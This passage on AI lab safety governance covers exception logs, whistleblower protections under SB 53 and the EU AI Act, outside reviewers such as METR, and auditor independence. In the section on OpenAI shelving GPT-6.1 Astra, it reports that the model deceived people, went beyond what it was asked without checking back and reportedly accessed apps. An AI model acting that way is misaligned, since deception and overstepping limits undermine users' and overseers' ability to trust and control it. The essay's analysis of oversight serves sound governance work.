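A useful record of an exception lists the rule being waived, who asked for the exception, who approved it, why, what safeguard replaces the missing one, and when the exception expires. Staff need to see the record before they act on the exception. A director reportedly had to ask for proof that the disputed GPT-4 approvals existed. If approvals count only once they are in a shared log, a leader can't create one by mentioning it in a meeting.

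The expiry date matters because people forget exceptions. Anthropic's setting for running models without certain filters extended to its contractors' platforms for nearly a year before anyone noticed. If the setting had lapsed every month, someone would have had to list who still needed it, and might have seen the contractors on the list.

A log can also reveal patterns across waivers. Waiving a slow test once may be sensible, but forty waivers of the same test suggest that either the test or the launch schedule is unrealistic.

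Companies can write exceptions into the policy itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. That acknowledgement at least lets outsiders object. But the company judges its competitor's safeguards when it most wants to catch up. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that standards could weaken across the industry. Each company could truthfully point to another that had relaxed its rules.

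### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 a safety standard stopped a launch at OpenAI. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

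This decision is evidence that safety concerns can outweigh a release date at a company under heavy competition. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers felt uneasy about it. The later decision suggests that such concerns now carry more weight.

However, OpenAI may have lost fairly little by cancelling this launch. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so customers already had a new flagship. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so the sales department may have wanted to shelve it too.

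We can put rough numbers on how much this matters. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the standard binds OpenAI's leaders and that they waive it whenever it costs too much. Leaders of the first kind would shelve a failing model 90% of the time. Leaders of the second kind would shelve it 60% of the time if they had just launched a good alternative. After seeing them shelve the model, we should raise the chance that the standard binds from 50% to

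0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If the company had badly needed the model, leaders of the second kind might have shelved it only 10% of the time. Shelving it would then have raised the chance to 90%. These percentages are invented, but keeping a standard is stronger evidence when it is harder to do.

The public also doesn't know who made the decision, whether anyone argued for release, or whether a written rule required the outcome. Leaders may have been free to decide either way and made a good choice this time. The case doesn't show how often models fall short and are released anyway. OpenAI confirmed its decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, so there may be other shelved models that nobody outside has heard of.

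### Reporting a manager

An exception log is complete only if people record every exception, and a manager who waives a test improperly has good reason to leave the waiver out. The manager's subordinates are the most likely to know about it, so they need a way to report it that doesn't go through the manager.

In the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about that executive. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations and commits the company to investigating them, while a separate policy prohibits retaliation. Anthropic's version deals more directly with powerful offenders because it gives staff a way to report the person who would normally receive their complaints.

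Both policies are promises by an employer, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU AI Act add legal protection. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers generally, including contractors and former employees |
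| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or certain colleagues with authority to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| What internal channels must provide | At large developers, anonymity and monthly updates | At employers with 50 or more workers, acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months |

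SB 53 also requires large developers to report these disclosures to their officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in them. The exclusion is a sensible safeguard against an accused leader reading the complaint first.

The law may still not help the engineer much. Suppose her manager, who has no authority to waive the review, orders her to skip it. If managing safety risks isn't part of her job, SB 53's special protection doesn't cover her, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. A small filter change is also unlikely to threaten a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. She has a better case if the lab's published safety framework includes the review, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their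 own frameworks.

That obligation gives a company a reason to write a framework that is hard to violate, because doing so reduces its exposure to fines. Stelling and colleagues report that the fine is up to $1 million per violation, and that it is legally unclear what counts as one. OpenAI keeps two documents and says that one of them, its Preparedness Framework, may go beyond what the law requires. An executive who waives a step the law doesn't require may break the company's policy without breaking the law, and an employee who reports it then has to rely mainly on the company's promise not to retaliate.

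Legal protection is also slow. An employee who loses her job may wait years for a court to decide whether her report was the real reason. Since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, its staff may reasonably wonder which conversations are safe, regardless of the policy.

### Reviewers from outside

Outside reviewers don't depend on a lab's managers for promotion, and they can publish what employees can't. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

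METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR was reviewing an argument about risk, not checking whether managers had followed the company's rules. It also doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

Reviewers have found ways to make secrecy less damaging. When METR (2026) reviewed a draft of an earlier Anthropic report, it promised to update its review if the final public version differed in ways that affected its opinion. This makes it harder for a company to get approval for one document and publish another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

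#### The auditors due by 31 December

Six companies have agreed with the White House to regular outside checks. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

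The commitment to "monitor model safety" might also not cover managers at all. An auditor could test a model thoroughly without asking who waived the previous test. To check on managers, auditors would need the exception log, freedom to choose which entries to examine, and permission to speak to the staff involved.

OpenAI's current arrangements show how hard this access is to get. Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November the company announced that staff from four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside it as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they can't read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them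 and isn't on a pre-approved list. An employee who wants to report a manager is probably not on the list, and may not want the company involved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because it is voluntary, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, think OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

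#### Auditors who depend on the company

Critics object that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from outside the AI industry, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories and assigned auditors to them at random. A central fund paid those auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

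The six AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. The auditors' work would be harder to check, because nobody can measure a model's honesty as easily as smoke from a chimney. There are also few qualified auditors.

An outside assessor can still depend on a company that isn't paying it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its six-week assessment. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company. In return, Transluce negotiated useful protections. It can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the unredacted findings.

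OpenAI also wants time to fix problems its assessors find before they publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay is reasonable for a security flaw that a thief could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that an executive skipped a test, since the company can't go back and run the test on time.

Barkett and colleagues want reviewers who need neither the companies' money nor their cooperation, like the US board that investigates air crashes. Only a government could give them that power. Until one does, a reviewer that depends on the companies is still worth having, as METR's criticism of Anthropic shows, provided it tells readers what it wasn't allowed to see.

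#### Checks that turn into paperwork

Any of these checks can become a form that somebody fills in afterwards, and even a check completed on time can fail, as NASA's launch reviews did before Challenger. Requiring more signatures won't necessarily help, because each signer may assume someone else has read the document.

A lab can test whether a check still works by submitting something it should reject. It could mix twenty weakly justified requests for exceptions in with the real ones and count how many the approvers refuse. If fifteen get through, the second signature isn't protecting much, even if the log looks complete. The lab could test the 30-minute rule by staging a severe alert during an ordinary run. Someone who doesn't report to the approvers should run these tests, and some of the weak requests should appear to come from the chief executive.
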